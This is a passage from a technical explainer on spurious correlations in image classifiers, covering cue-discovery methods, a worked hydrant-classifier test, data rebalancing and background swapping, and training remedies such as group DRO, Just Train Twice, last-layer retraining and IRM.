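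The husky experiment gave a much better result, but snow is easy to see, and many of the students had suspected it before they saw the highlighted regions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also gives a more positive assessment, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. For now, the maps seem most useful for following up a visible cue that someone already suspects. Even then, a bright patch only suggests that the classifier uses the cue, and editing the picture to see whether the answer changes is a way to test this.

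### Letting the classifier suggest the cues

A map shows which parts of one photograph a score comes from. Looking for features that recur across hundreds of photographs of the same class helps to find cues that nobody suspects. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes such a search through all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The search starts from the same weighted sum as the class activation map. For each training picture of a class, the researchers listed how much each of the 2,048 features added to the class score. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most from picture to picture. If some hummingbird pictures contain a feeder and others do not, the features that respond to feeders will rise and fall together and form a component. Up to a constant, the score is the sum of the components:

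$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

So $\alpha_l(x)$ is the part of the score for picture $x$ that comes from component $l$.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers had a program start from a plain grey image and alter it to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. With most networks this produces meaningless noise, so they used one trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, which produces recognisable shapes. For each class they kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person looked at these images, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$ and saliency maps for all of them, and marked a component as spurious if all three showed mainly something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious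 components in 233 classes remained.

One of the hummingbird components responded to bird feeders. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15%. To test whether a feeder alone was enough to produce the label, the researchers looked for photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird. Four networks, three of them trained in the ordinary way, labelled such pictures "hummingbird", even when bees were sitting on the feeder and although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Similarly, graffiti led to the label "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves to "koala".

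These are real photographs, so bad editing cannot explain the errors. But the researchers deliberately kept pictures that all four networks misclassified, so the examples prove that a feeder can be enough to cause an error, but they don't show how often this happens. The larger test set, built from 100 of the cues, has a milder version of the same problem because it includes only pictures that at least two of the four networks misclassified. It can still be used to compare other networks with one another.

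Ranking the pictures is a simpler way to use such features. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended Singla and Feizi's earlier project to all of ImageNet. People judged the five most important features of every class and marked 630 of the 5,000 as spurious, in 357 classes. Each picture $x$ of class $c$ then gets a score for how strongly it shows its class's spurious features:

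$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in picture $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that strength over the class. Pictures of otters in rippling water rank highest, and pictures of otters on land rank lowest.

The difference in accuracy between the two ends is a quick measure of reliance on the cues. All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse at the low end, and the classes with large gaps were similar across models. They infer that a model's training data matter far more than its training method. They may be right, but the two ends contain different photographs rather than edited versions of the same ones, so the gaps could also agree because otters on land, for example, are harder for any model to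 recognize.

Besides the known link between gender and hair colour in CelebA, Wang and colleagues found that skin colour also varied with the label when they looked at the pictures at the top and bottom of their rankings. Other researchers seem to have missed this cue, which might make a classifier fail on blond people with brown skin. Neither search finds every cue, however. For example, Singla and Feizi's features did not include the hummingbird's feeder.

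*Sebra* (2025), a later ranking method, suggests checking a ranking by training one model on the pictures at the top and another on those at the bottom. If the ranking is good, the first model should do badly on an unbiased test and the second should do well.

### Grouping the mistakes

Another approach is to look for what the classifier's errors have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of detectors for collapsed lungs that rely on chest drains. Doctors insert these drains as treatment, so such a detector tends to miss untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

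Domino uses a model like CLIP to represent each picture in a form that can be compared with text. It then looks for groups of similar pictures on which the classifier makes similar mistakes, and finds the phrase that best describes each group. If a bird detector learned from pictures in which birds usually appear against the sky, Domino should find a group of pictures of empty skies in which the detector wrongly reports a bird.

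The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew which group it should find, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the right group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. Because it missed almost two thirds of the known problems, a failure to find any is only weak evidence that a classifier is sound.

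Grouping mistakes also works only if the classifier makes some, and it may make none on a test set in which every hydrant stands on a pavement. It would have been hard to discover in this way that PASCAL's horse classifier relied partly on copyright tags, because the tags helped it do well.

### One cue in several places

A background or a hospital can affect different pictures in different ways, and an average over the whole dataset may hide these differences. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for recurring patterns within a dataset by comparing saliency maps from three models: the model being checked, one trained to recognise the suspected cue, and a reference model trained on data in which the cue does not predict the label.

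For each picture, they divide the three maps into a grid and rank the squares by brightness. They then remove from the first two rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can predict. If what is left of the two still agrees, the model under test is probably looking where the cue is. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the rankings from the tested model, the cue model and the reference model, and let $r_{u|w}$ and $r_{v|w}$ be what remains of $u$ and $v$. The agreement is their correlation:

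$$\rho = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

A program then sorts the pictures into eight groups according to where the agreement comes from. In one group from CelebA, the ten most typical pictures were mostly of blond men, and the classifier got nine of the ten wrong. On all five datasets in the study, the 20% of new pictures rated riskiest based on these groups contained well over 20% of the errors, so they are a good place to start checking for problems.

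The method finds several patterns for one known cue, not several unknown cues. Its reference model also needs balanced data, which a developer with only pavement photographs does not have. Achara and colleagues suggest first using a method such as Domino to propose candidate cues.

Their results also show how masking can mislead. They covered an eighth of each picture and measured the gap in accuracy between the groups on which a classifier did best and worst. For a transformer trained on chest X-rays, covering random squares widened the gap by 23 points, compared with 21 points for covering the squares that seemed to matter most for the diagnosis. Covering part of a picture makes it unlike the training pictures, and that alone can cause errors.

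### When removing a cue comes too late

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied how far into a network one can still remove a cue's effect by intervening at the place where the cue appeared. Their title says that classifiers keep using visual cues "after they are removed", which refers to removal inside the network, after it has started processing an image that contains the cue. The study did not show that a classifier uses a cue, such as a pavement, that was never in the image.

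They began with two versions of a picture, one with the cue and one without, and ran both through the same network. At a chosen layer, they took the run with the cue and replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the other run. The rest of the network then continued as usual. If $z$ is the final score for the original answer, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undid is

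$$W = \frac{z_{\text{with cue}} - z_{\text{replaced}}}{z_{\text{with cue}} - z_{\text{without cue}}}$$

In early layers $W$ is close to 1. In later layers it falls towards 0, because the network has already passed information about the cue to other positions. In 86 to 93% of the pairs, $W$ fell below a set threshold and stayed there, typically about 60% of the way through the network. These figures exclude pairs in which the edit failed or the cue had little effect.

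This supports the earlier caution that the brightest patch in a class activation map may not be where the decisive cue was, because these maps describe the last layers. Removing the cue from the photograph itself avoids this problem.

### A test for the hydrant

Suppose a water company suspects that its hydrant classifier relies on pavements. Before testing this, the company should write down the suspected cue and the result it expects, such as the classifier recognising fewer hydrants on lawns. If it instead tested 20 harmless cues, each at the customary 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one would look harmful by luck would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Any cue found this way needs a second test on new photographs.

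The company then takes 400 photographs that were not in the training data, each showing a hydrant on a pavement, and makes two edited versions of each. One replaces the pavement with a lawn, and the other with a different pavement. Both edits use the same software and the same outline around the hydrant. Someone who has not seen the classifier's answers checks that the hydrant is intact in both, and discards the original and both edits if it is not.

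| Version | Hydrants recognised |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 376 of 400 (94%) |
| Different pavement | 368 of 400 (92%) |
| Lawn | 328 of 400 (82%) |

The 2-point drop from the first row to the second appears to come from the editing itself, so the fair comparison is between the two edited versions, which differ by 10 points.

To calculate the margin of error, the company counts the photographs on which the classifier's success depends on the background. Say it recognises $b = 52$ hydrants only on the pavement and $c = 12$ only on the lawn. With $n = 400$, the difference and its 95% margin are

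$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{40}{400} = 10\%, \qquad \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{400}\sqrt{60} \approx 3.8\%$$

The true difference is therefore probably between 6 and 14 points for photographs of this kind. This range accounts only for chance in the choice of photographs. It does not account for bad editing, and the lawns may look less convincing than the pavements.

One way to check is to reverse the test by replacing the real lawn behind a hydrant with an artificial pavement. If accuracy rises, clumsy editing is an unlikely explanation, since it would normally lower accuracy. The company could also avoid editing by photographing a few hydrants in its own warehouse, much as ObjectNet's workers photographed household objects to order. It could also put pavements behind garden pumps to see whether the classifier starts to call the pumps hydrants.

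A small difference would not show that the classifier ignores the background, because if the result were 1 point with the same margin, the real effect could still be almost 5 points. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 6,000 photographs if the background affected the same share of answers. The classifier might also recognise a street by its kerb and storm drain when the pavement is gone, so the company should make another version that replaces all three.

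## How far does changing the training images help?

If the water company's classifier relies on pavements, the company can change its training photographs so that pavements no longer predict hydrants. It could drop some photographs, edit them, generate new ones or send someone out with a camera, and the cost rises roughly in that order. All four options aim at the same condition for a label $y$ and a spurious cue $a$:

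$$P(a\mid y) = P(a)$$

If 60% of all the company's photographs show a pavement, then 60% of its hydrant photographs should show one too.

### Dropping some of the photographs

Developers often train on only part of a collection to save computing time. Many methods score each picture by how far a trained model's answer is from the correct one, then keep the hardest or the easiest pictures. A model that relies on pavements to recognise hydrants will probably do badly on a picture of one on a lawn, so keeping the hardest pictures should weaken the link between hydrants and pavements, and keeping the easiest should strengthen it.

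In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten datasets with known cues, eight of them image datasets. The table shows some results after training on 40% of each dataset. The figures are worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the classifier handles worst. For the last column, the researchers used cue labels to pick equal numbers of each combination, as far as the dataset allowed.

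| Dataset and cue | Random pictures | Hardest | Easiest | Random, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 64.0% |
| CelebA (gender, for hair colour) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Training on the hardest pictures worked better than training on random ones for six of the eight image datasets. On CelebA it worked much worse, and the easiest pictures worked best. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't tell in advance whether choosing the hardest pictures will help or hurt.

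Very small selections cause another problem. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only the hardest few per cent of pictures, the selection was the least biased of all, but worst-group accuracy was often lower than with random pictures. Even with the same number of pictures from each group, the hardest ones did about the same as random ones or worse, perhaps because they include mislabelled and very odd pictures. The easiest pictures gave better average accuracy at these sizes but did worse than random ones on the worst group, so a developer who checked only the average would miss this.

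Selecting images can work better when someone has recorded the cue. Stojnić and colleagues chose a sample of web images in which camera details were only weakly linked to topics, and training on it produced better object recognition than training on two other samples of the same size. But they had about 40 million images to choose from and kept 6.4 million. A company with 100 photographs of hydrants on lawns would have to throw away most of its pavement photographs to balance the two.

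### Swapping the backgrounds

Editing can create the missing combinations. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this in three steps.

A small network first learns to find the object. It divides each picture into 16 by 16 squares and estimates which contain part of the object. To train it for Waterbirds, one person marked the squares in 287 of the 4,795 training pictures, which took a little over four hours.

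The program then uses two thresholds to separate the bird from its background. For the cut-out bird, it keeps only the squares most likely to show the bird, so that little of the old background is included. For the background, it removes every square that might contain any part of the bird, and a second network fills the hole. If part of a wing remained, this network might extend it into a new bird.

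Finally, the program resizes, rotates and moves the bird. It pastes the bird onto the background of another picture, whose class it chooses at random, and keeps the bird's label. In the earlier example of hydrants and garden pumps, this would put a pavement behind half of the hydrants and half of the pumps. The background's contribution to the log-odds would fall from 2.94 to $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$.

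About 5% of the Waterbirds training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background. With these pictures included, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, and background swapping beat all the other methods, the best of which reached 90.7%. When Roder and Schweighofer removed them, standard training fell to 33.4%, while background swapping still reached 92.2%. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes, swapping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 38 points in five of the six versions and made almost no difference in the easiest one.

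These results may be too favourable, because every test used composite or generated pictures. The Waterbirds test pictures show pasted birds, so a network trained on pasted birds is tested on the same kind of image. On ordinary photographs, Xiao and colleagues' network scored 11 points lower when they trained it on pasted objects, even with backgrounds from the right class. Mixing in unedited photographs should reduce that loss, but it also brings back part of the background cue. In the example, if the company edited only half of its pictures, 72.5% of the hydrants would still have a pavement behind them, and the background would contribute $\ln(0.725/0.275) \approx 0.97$.

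Accuracy fell sharply when the marked squares left out the edges of the bird, but hardly changed when they included some extra background. The quality of the filling made little difference. Even filling the hole left by cutting out the bird with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points.

Pasting also leaves traces, such as hard edges, which become a new cue if they predict the label. If the company swapped the backgrounds of its hydrants but not of its parking meters, a classifier could learn that pasted edges mean "hydrant". The company should therefore edit every class the same way.

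Swapping also removes context that helps classify unclear objects. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured a loss of this kind on small pictures of cats and dogs. Without added cues such as a coloured border, a network could tell the animals apart only about 73% of the time. Making the cues useless lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups that should have been unaffected, because the network had used the cues to classify animals it couldn't recognise.

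### Random changes and masks

Altering pictures at random takes less effort than cutting out objects, but strong alterations can make results worse. Roder and Schweighofer tried blending pairs of pictures, pasting a rectangle from one picture into another and changing the colours. On Waterbirds without the exceptions, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that these changes strengthen the reliance on backgrounds. For example, a rectangle from the corner of a hydrant photograph may contain only pavement but still count towards the label "hydrant".

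Masks can target whatever the classifier currently relies on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, look for the regions of a picture whose removal shifts the prediction towards another class, for example from "goose" to "coot". They blur or smooth those regions and train the network to give the original label anyway, so that it has to learn from what remains. This directly addresses gradient starvation, because a network that already classifies a picture correctly from the head alone gets little training signal from the wings.

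With CLIP, Chen and colleagues report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other depictions of familiar objects. Neither test measures reliance on backgrounds. The method also doesn't identify which regions belong to the object, although the researchers use a filter to reject masks that destroy the picture's meaning.

### Generating the missing pictures

An image generator could put a hydrant on a lawn without anyone marking squares. Alavi built a system that compares captions of pictures a classifier gets wrong with captions of pictures it confidently gets right. A language model suggests what differs, such as the background, and a generator edits the training pictures accordingly. Another model checks the edits. The table compares the results with those from exact edits, which were possible where researchers had assembled the pictures from separate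 parts. The figures are again worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Spawrious, two hard versions | 55.1% and 34.1% | 73.2% and 46.5% | not available |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | not available |

The generated edits fell short mainly because they often failed to change the cue. Only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. The edits rarely damaged the object.

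However, accuracy can drop sharply if editing damages the objects in a few images. In a separate test on photographs of birds, Alavi used two cues, the background and a watermark, and edited only the background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the pictures with one from the other class and kept the old label. The wrong labels made the bird a less reliable guide, so the network relied more on the watermark. A company can look for such errors by checking a random sample of its edits. If 5% were faulty, a sample of 50 would include at least one faulty edit about 92% of the time.

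Fully generated pictures may introduce hidden cues. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on generated pictures of ImageNet's classes, all saved with the same JPEG setting. The networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that generators copy the traces of this processing from their own training data, along with the links between traces and subjects. But because the generated pictures were all saved the same way, the networks also had no chance to learn to ignore differences in how pictures are saved, which might explain part of the result.

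### Rendering and photographing new views

3D models can supply new camera angles, which changing the background doesn't do. Alcorn and colleagues tested whether this helps by adding random poses of their 30 objects to ImageNet and training AlexNet on the combined set. On new poses of those 30 objects, its typical error rate was 6.7%, compared with 99.7% for an ordinary AlexNet. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error rate was still 89.2%, compared with 99.8%.

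The network had apparently learned what those particular objects look like from all sides, but little about how buses or benches in general look when turned. This is to be expected with one 3D model per class, since a network that has seen only one bus upside down can recognise it by its particular paint and windows. Alcorn and colleagues thought many more 3D objects might help, but expected more from networks that represent three-dimensional shape. AlexNet dates from 2012, so the result is weak evidence about newer networks.

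New photographs avoid both pasted edges and unrealistic renderings. A company could ask photographers to use randomly assigned viewpoints and backgrounds, as the ObjectNet team did for its test set. This breaks the correlations between the object and whatever the instructions vary. A cue that nobody thought to vary can still correlate with the object, and the classifier may do worse when that cue is missing.

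### When removing one cue exposes another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a scene with another object beside it. City cars, such as sedans, usually have a city background and a city object, often a fire hydrant. Country cars, such as pickup trucks, usually have a country road and a country object, such as a cow. The background and the object each match the car's label in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other.

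One method they tested drops pictures until the groups are equal in size, which imitates a collector who has controlled for a list of cues. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of test picture.

| Training pictures | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced for background only | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
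| Balanced for object only | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing one cue solved the problem with that cue but made the classifier much worse when the other cue was unusual. Balancing both avoided this, but it left only about 80 of the 8,000 pictures, ten for each of the eight combinations, which probably explains its low overall accuracy. Other methods that kept all the pictures but used labels for only one cue also made the classifier worse when the other cue was unusual, though by less.

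Li and colleagues describe this as a game of Whac-A-Mole, in which suppressing one cue increases reliance on another. Alavi shows that suppressing a cue can lower accuracy even if the classifier gives the other cue no more weight than before. Suppose a hydrant's shape is worth 2.20 in log-odds, the pavement 2.94, and a company logo printed on most of the hydrant photographs 2.20. The classifier adds a cue's value if the cue is usual, subtracts it if the cue is unusual, and ignores any cue that training has made useless. It is right if the total is above zero.

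| Hydrant photograph | Both cues in use | Logo made useless | Both made useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement, logo | +7.34 | +5.14 | +2.20 |
| Pavement, no logo | +2.94 | +5.14 | +2.20 |
| Lawn, logo | +1.45 | −0.75 | +2.20 |
| Lawn, no logo | −2.94 | −0.75 | +2.20 |

At first, the logo offsets the misleading lawn in the third row. Without the logo's contribution, the classifier misclassifies that photograph, although the worst total improves from −2.94 to −0.75. In Alavi's simplified model, making another cue useless never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups.

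The UrbanCars results largely fit this account. After balancing for one cue, accuracy was nearly the same whether that cue was usual or unusual (56.2% and 56.8% in one comparison, 32.9% and 30.7% in the other). But balancing for the object raised accuracy by only two percentage points when both cues were unusual, so the classifier may also have relied more on the background, perhaps because it had only a tenth of the pictures to learn from. The side effects were smaller in Alavi's photographs of birds. Making the watermark useless as a cue lowered accuracy on birds with an unusual background from 91.9% to 86.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%.

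### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the middle, often the name of a factory. None of the test pictures of cartons do. To measure how much classifiers rely on the writing, they added a similar transparent watermark to every test picture. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall, but rose by 40 points on cartons.

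The rise on cartons is the better evidence of a shortcut. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only about 8 percentage points, so most of the new errors must have involved other labels. The watermark probably also makes objects harder to see.

The researchers then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures altered to counter one cue at a time. Smaller numbers in the table mean less reliance on the cue.

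| Training pictures | Carton accuracy gained from watermark | Accuracy lost when textures change | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks added at random | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures repainted | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds changed | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, with separate last layers | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues count the rise from 30 to 36 as another case of Whac-A-Mole. But the test set has only 50 carton pictures, so the rise is a difference of three pictures. The changes in the background gap are half a point or less. The evidence from ImageNet is therefore much weaker than the evidence from UrbanCars.

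Their remedy, shown in the last row, trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, and another layer sets how much weight each one gets for a given picture. This reduced reliance on all three cues, but someone had to know about all three beforehand.

### Why camera traces behaved differently

By contrast, Stojnić and colleagues found that training their added layer on JPEG settings alone also reduced sensitivity to the other traces. They suggest that networks use a broad class of fine pixel detail rather than separate traces.

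Compression, resizing and cameras all alter fine detail, so a network that pays less attention to such detail would plausibly become less sensitive to all of them. A city street and a fire hydrant share no feature that a network could learn to ignore in the same way. When Alavi made four of eight visible or artificial cues useless, the benefit did not carry over to the other four. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

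The strength of the cues may matter too. In UrbanCars, each cue predicts the label 95% of the time, so a classifier loses a lot of useful information when one is removed, whereas JPEG settings in ordinary ImageNet are only weakly linked to the classes and provide little information about them.

The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues tested pictures in which one cue was misleading while the other still helped, the condition in which a loss of support appears. Stojnić and colleagues varied one trace at a time and did not check whether their networks relied more on backgrounds afterwards. A fairer comparison would link both the JPEG setting and the resizing method strongly to ImageNet's classes, independently of each other, and then remove only one of the links. If accuracy fell on pictures with a misleading resizing trace, camera and file traces would have the same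 problem as streets and hydrants.

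## How far does changing the training method help?

A company that can't edit or replace its photographs can still change how training uses them. Standard training counts every photograph equally, so a rare combination such as a hydrant on a lawn hardly affects what the classifier learns. Most alternatives make such combinations count for more. They differ mainly in how much the company has to know about the cue beforehand.

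Researchers usually test these methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto an ocean, a lake or one of two types of forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

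### How an average hides a group

The table's group sizes come from *ExMap* (2024), and its accuracy figures come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which measured accuracy on new pictures after standard training.

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
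| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, which has $n_g$ of the $n$ pictures, standard training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g$$

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%. When each group's accuracy is weighted by its share of the training images, the average accuracy is 97.3%. If the network had misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would still have been 96.5%.

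Average accuracy can hide failures on real photographs too. In a test on skin images in *SpurCon* (2026), a simple classifier had a higher average accuracy than the proposed method but scored zero on its worst group.

### Making rare pictures count for more

The simplest remedy weights each picture by $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of pictures in its group, so that every group has the same total weight. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Balanced sampling draws pictures from each group equally often, which has the same effect on average. Subsampling discards pictures until the groups are equal, which leaves 56 per group, or 224 of the 4,795. All three methods need a background label for every training picture.

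Weighting does little if the network memorises the training set, because multiplying a loss of almost zero by 62 still gives almost zero. After long standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training picture correctly, but only 60.0% of new pictures in the group where it did worst.

Stopping training early or penalising large parameter values can prevent memorisation. On their own, these limits sharply reduced worst-group accuracy, to 21.3% with a strong penalty and 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data. A network that can't fit every picture misclassifies the ones that affect the average least. When the limits were combined with equal group weights, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0%.

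### Group DRO

Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, since some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses and rescales all the weights to add up to 1:

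$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Here is one update with invented losses, equal starting weights of 0.25 and $\eta = 1$, which is larger than researchers normally use.

| Group | Loss | $e^{L_g}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
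| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.15 |

Waterbirds on land now have 41% of the weight, compared with 1.2% in standard training. If their loss falls below another group's, the other group's weight starts to catch up with theirs.

Small groups are also easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

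Group DRO had a modest advantage over fixed, equal weights after similar tuning. Its accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for equal weights. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, the figures were 88.9% and 83.3%.

Group DRO needs cue labels for all the training pictures, but the labels can be imperfect. In another CelebA test, the researchers replaced the gender labels with labels for wearing lipstick and added labels for four irrelevant properties, such as smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for standard training.

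### Training twice

Just Train Twice, a method by Liu and colleagues, needs no cue labels for the training pictures. It trains a first network in the standard way for a limited time and lists the training pictures that the network gets wrong. These should include many birds on unusual backgrounds, because the first network relies heavily on the background. The method then trains a second network on a set in which each listed picture appears many times. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first network made 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with many more or fewer.

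The list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But more than half of the list, calculated from the published figures, was waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that these pictures were on the list because waterbirds are the rarer class. When they removed these pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from balancing the two labels, which doesn't require training a first network.

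### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a cheaper remedy:

1. Train a network on all the pictures in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the features into scores for the labels.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of pictures with equally large groups, leaving the other layers unchanged.

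Only the small set needs cue labels. The researchers took it from pictures the network had not trained on, because reusing training pictures worked less well. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

This could suit a company with thousands of photographs of hydrants on pavements and only 100 of hydrants on lawns. It could train the earlier layers on everything and save the lawn photographs for the balanced set, instead of discarding most of its photographs.

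The method's success, like Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, suggests that networks given standard training had learned to detect the birds but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a network on pictures in which the background *always* matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds on grey scored 95.5%.

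Because these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, the researchers also trained a small network from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the label, a new last layer could not fully recover the information that distinguishes cars from trucks. When 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, it recovered nearly all of that information. Standard training can therefore fail to learn the object's features, but in this test it did so only when the cue was perfect and the object was much harder to learn than the cue.

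Retraining only the last layer also cannot add features that the network lacks. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures raised its preference for shape over texture only from 21% to 34%. Geirhos and colleagues got 81% by training a whole network on such pictures.

### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martín Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't need labels for the cue itself. It needs pictures from several environments, such as different towns, and looks for features for which a single final classifier is the best possible in all of them. If $\Phi$ turns a picture into features, $w$ turns the features into a label and $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the aim is

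$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{where } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

In the example of the hydrants and garden pumps, if the shape matches the label in 90% of the pictures from each of two towns, the best weight for the shape is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in both. If the background matches the label in 95% of the pictures from one town and 80% from the other, its best weight is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ in the first and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the second. No single weight for the background is best in both towns, so IRM should drop the background and keep the shape.

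This works only if the cue's reliability varies between the towns. If the background were 95% reliable in both, IRM would accept it along with the shape, even if it failed in a third town. IRM could also reject the shape if blurry photographs made it less reliable in one town. A large network that memorises every picture has almost no loss in either town, so it nearly satisfies the condition whatever features it uses. Finding the best classifier for every environment at each step also takes a lot of computation, so practical versions replace the condition with a penalty that approximates it.

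### Skateboards without people

The methods so far aim to make the classifier ignore the cue. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) wanted a classifier that could recognise a skateboard without a rider but still use the rider as a cue when one is present.

COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with more labels, has 2,209 pictures of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. Skateboards also usually appear with people, and photographers tend to take those pictures from similar viewpoints. The few pictures of skateboards alone show more varied viewpoints. A classifier trained on such data may therefore have trouble with a lone skateboard, because the rider is missing and the angle is unfamiliar.

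To find the objects that depend most on a companion, the researchers trained a standard classifier and compared its scores on held-out pictures that all contained object $b$:

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average score for } b \text{ when } z \text{ is present}}{\text{average score for } b \text{ when } z \text{ is absent}}$$

They kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios among objects that often appear together, and tried two remedies.

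The first uses class activation maps. Whenever a picture contains both objects, the training penalises overlap between their maps:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_p M_{\text{skateboard}}(p)\,M_{\text{person}}(p)$$

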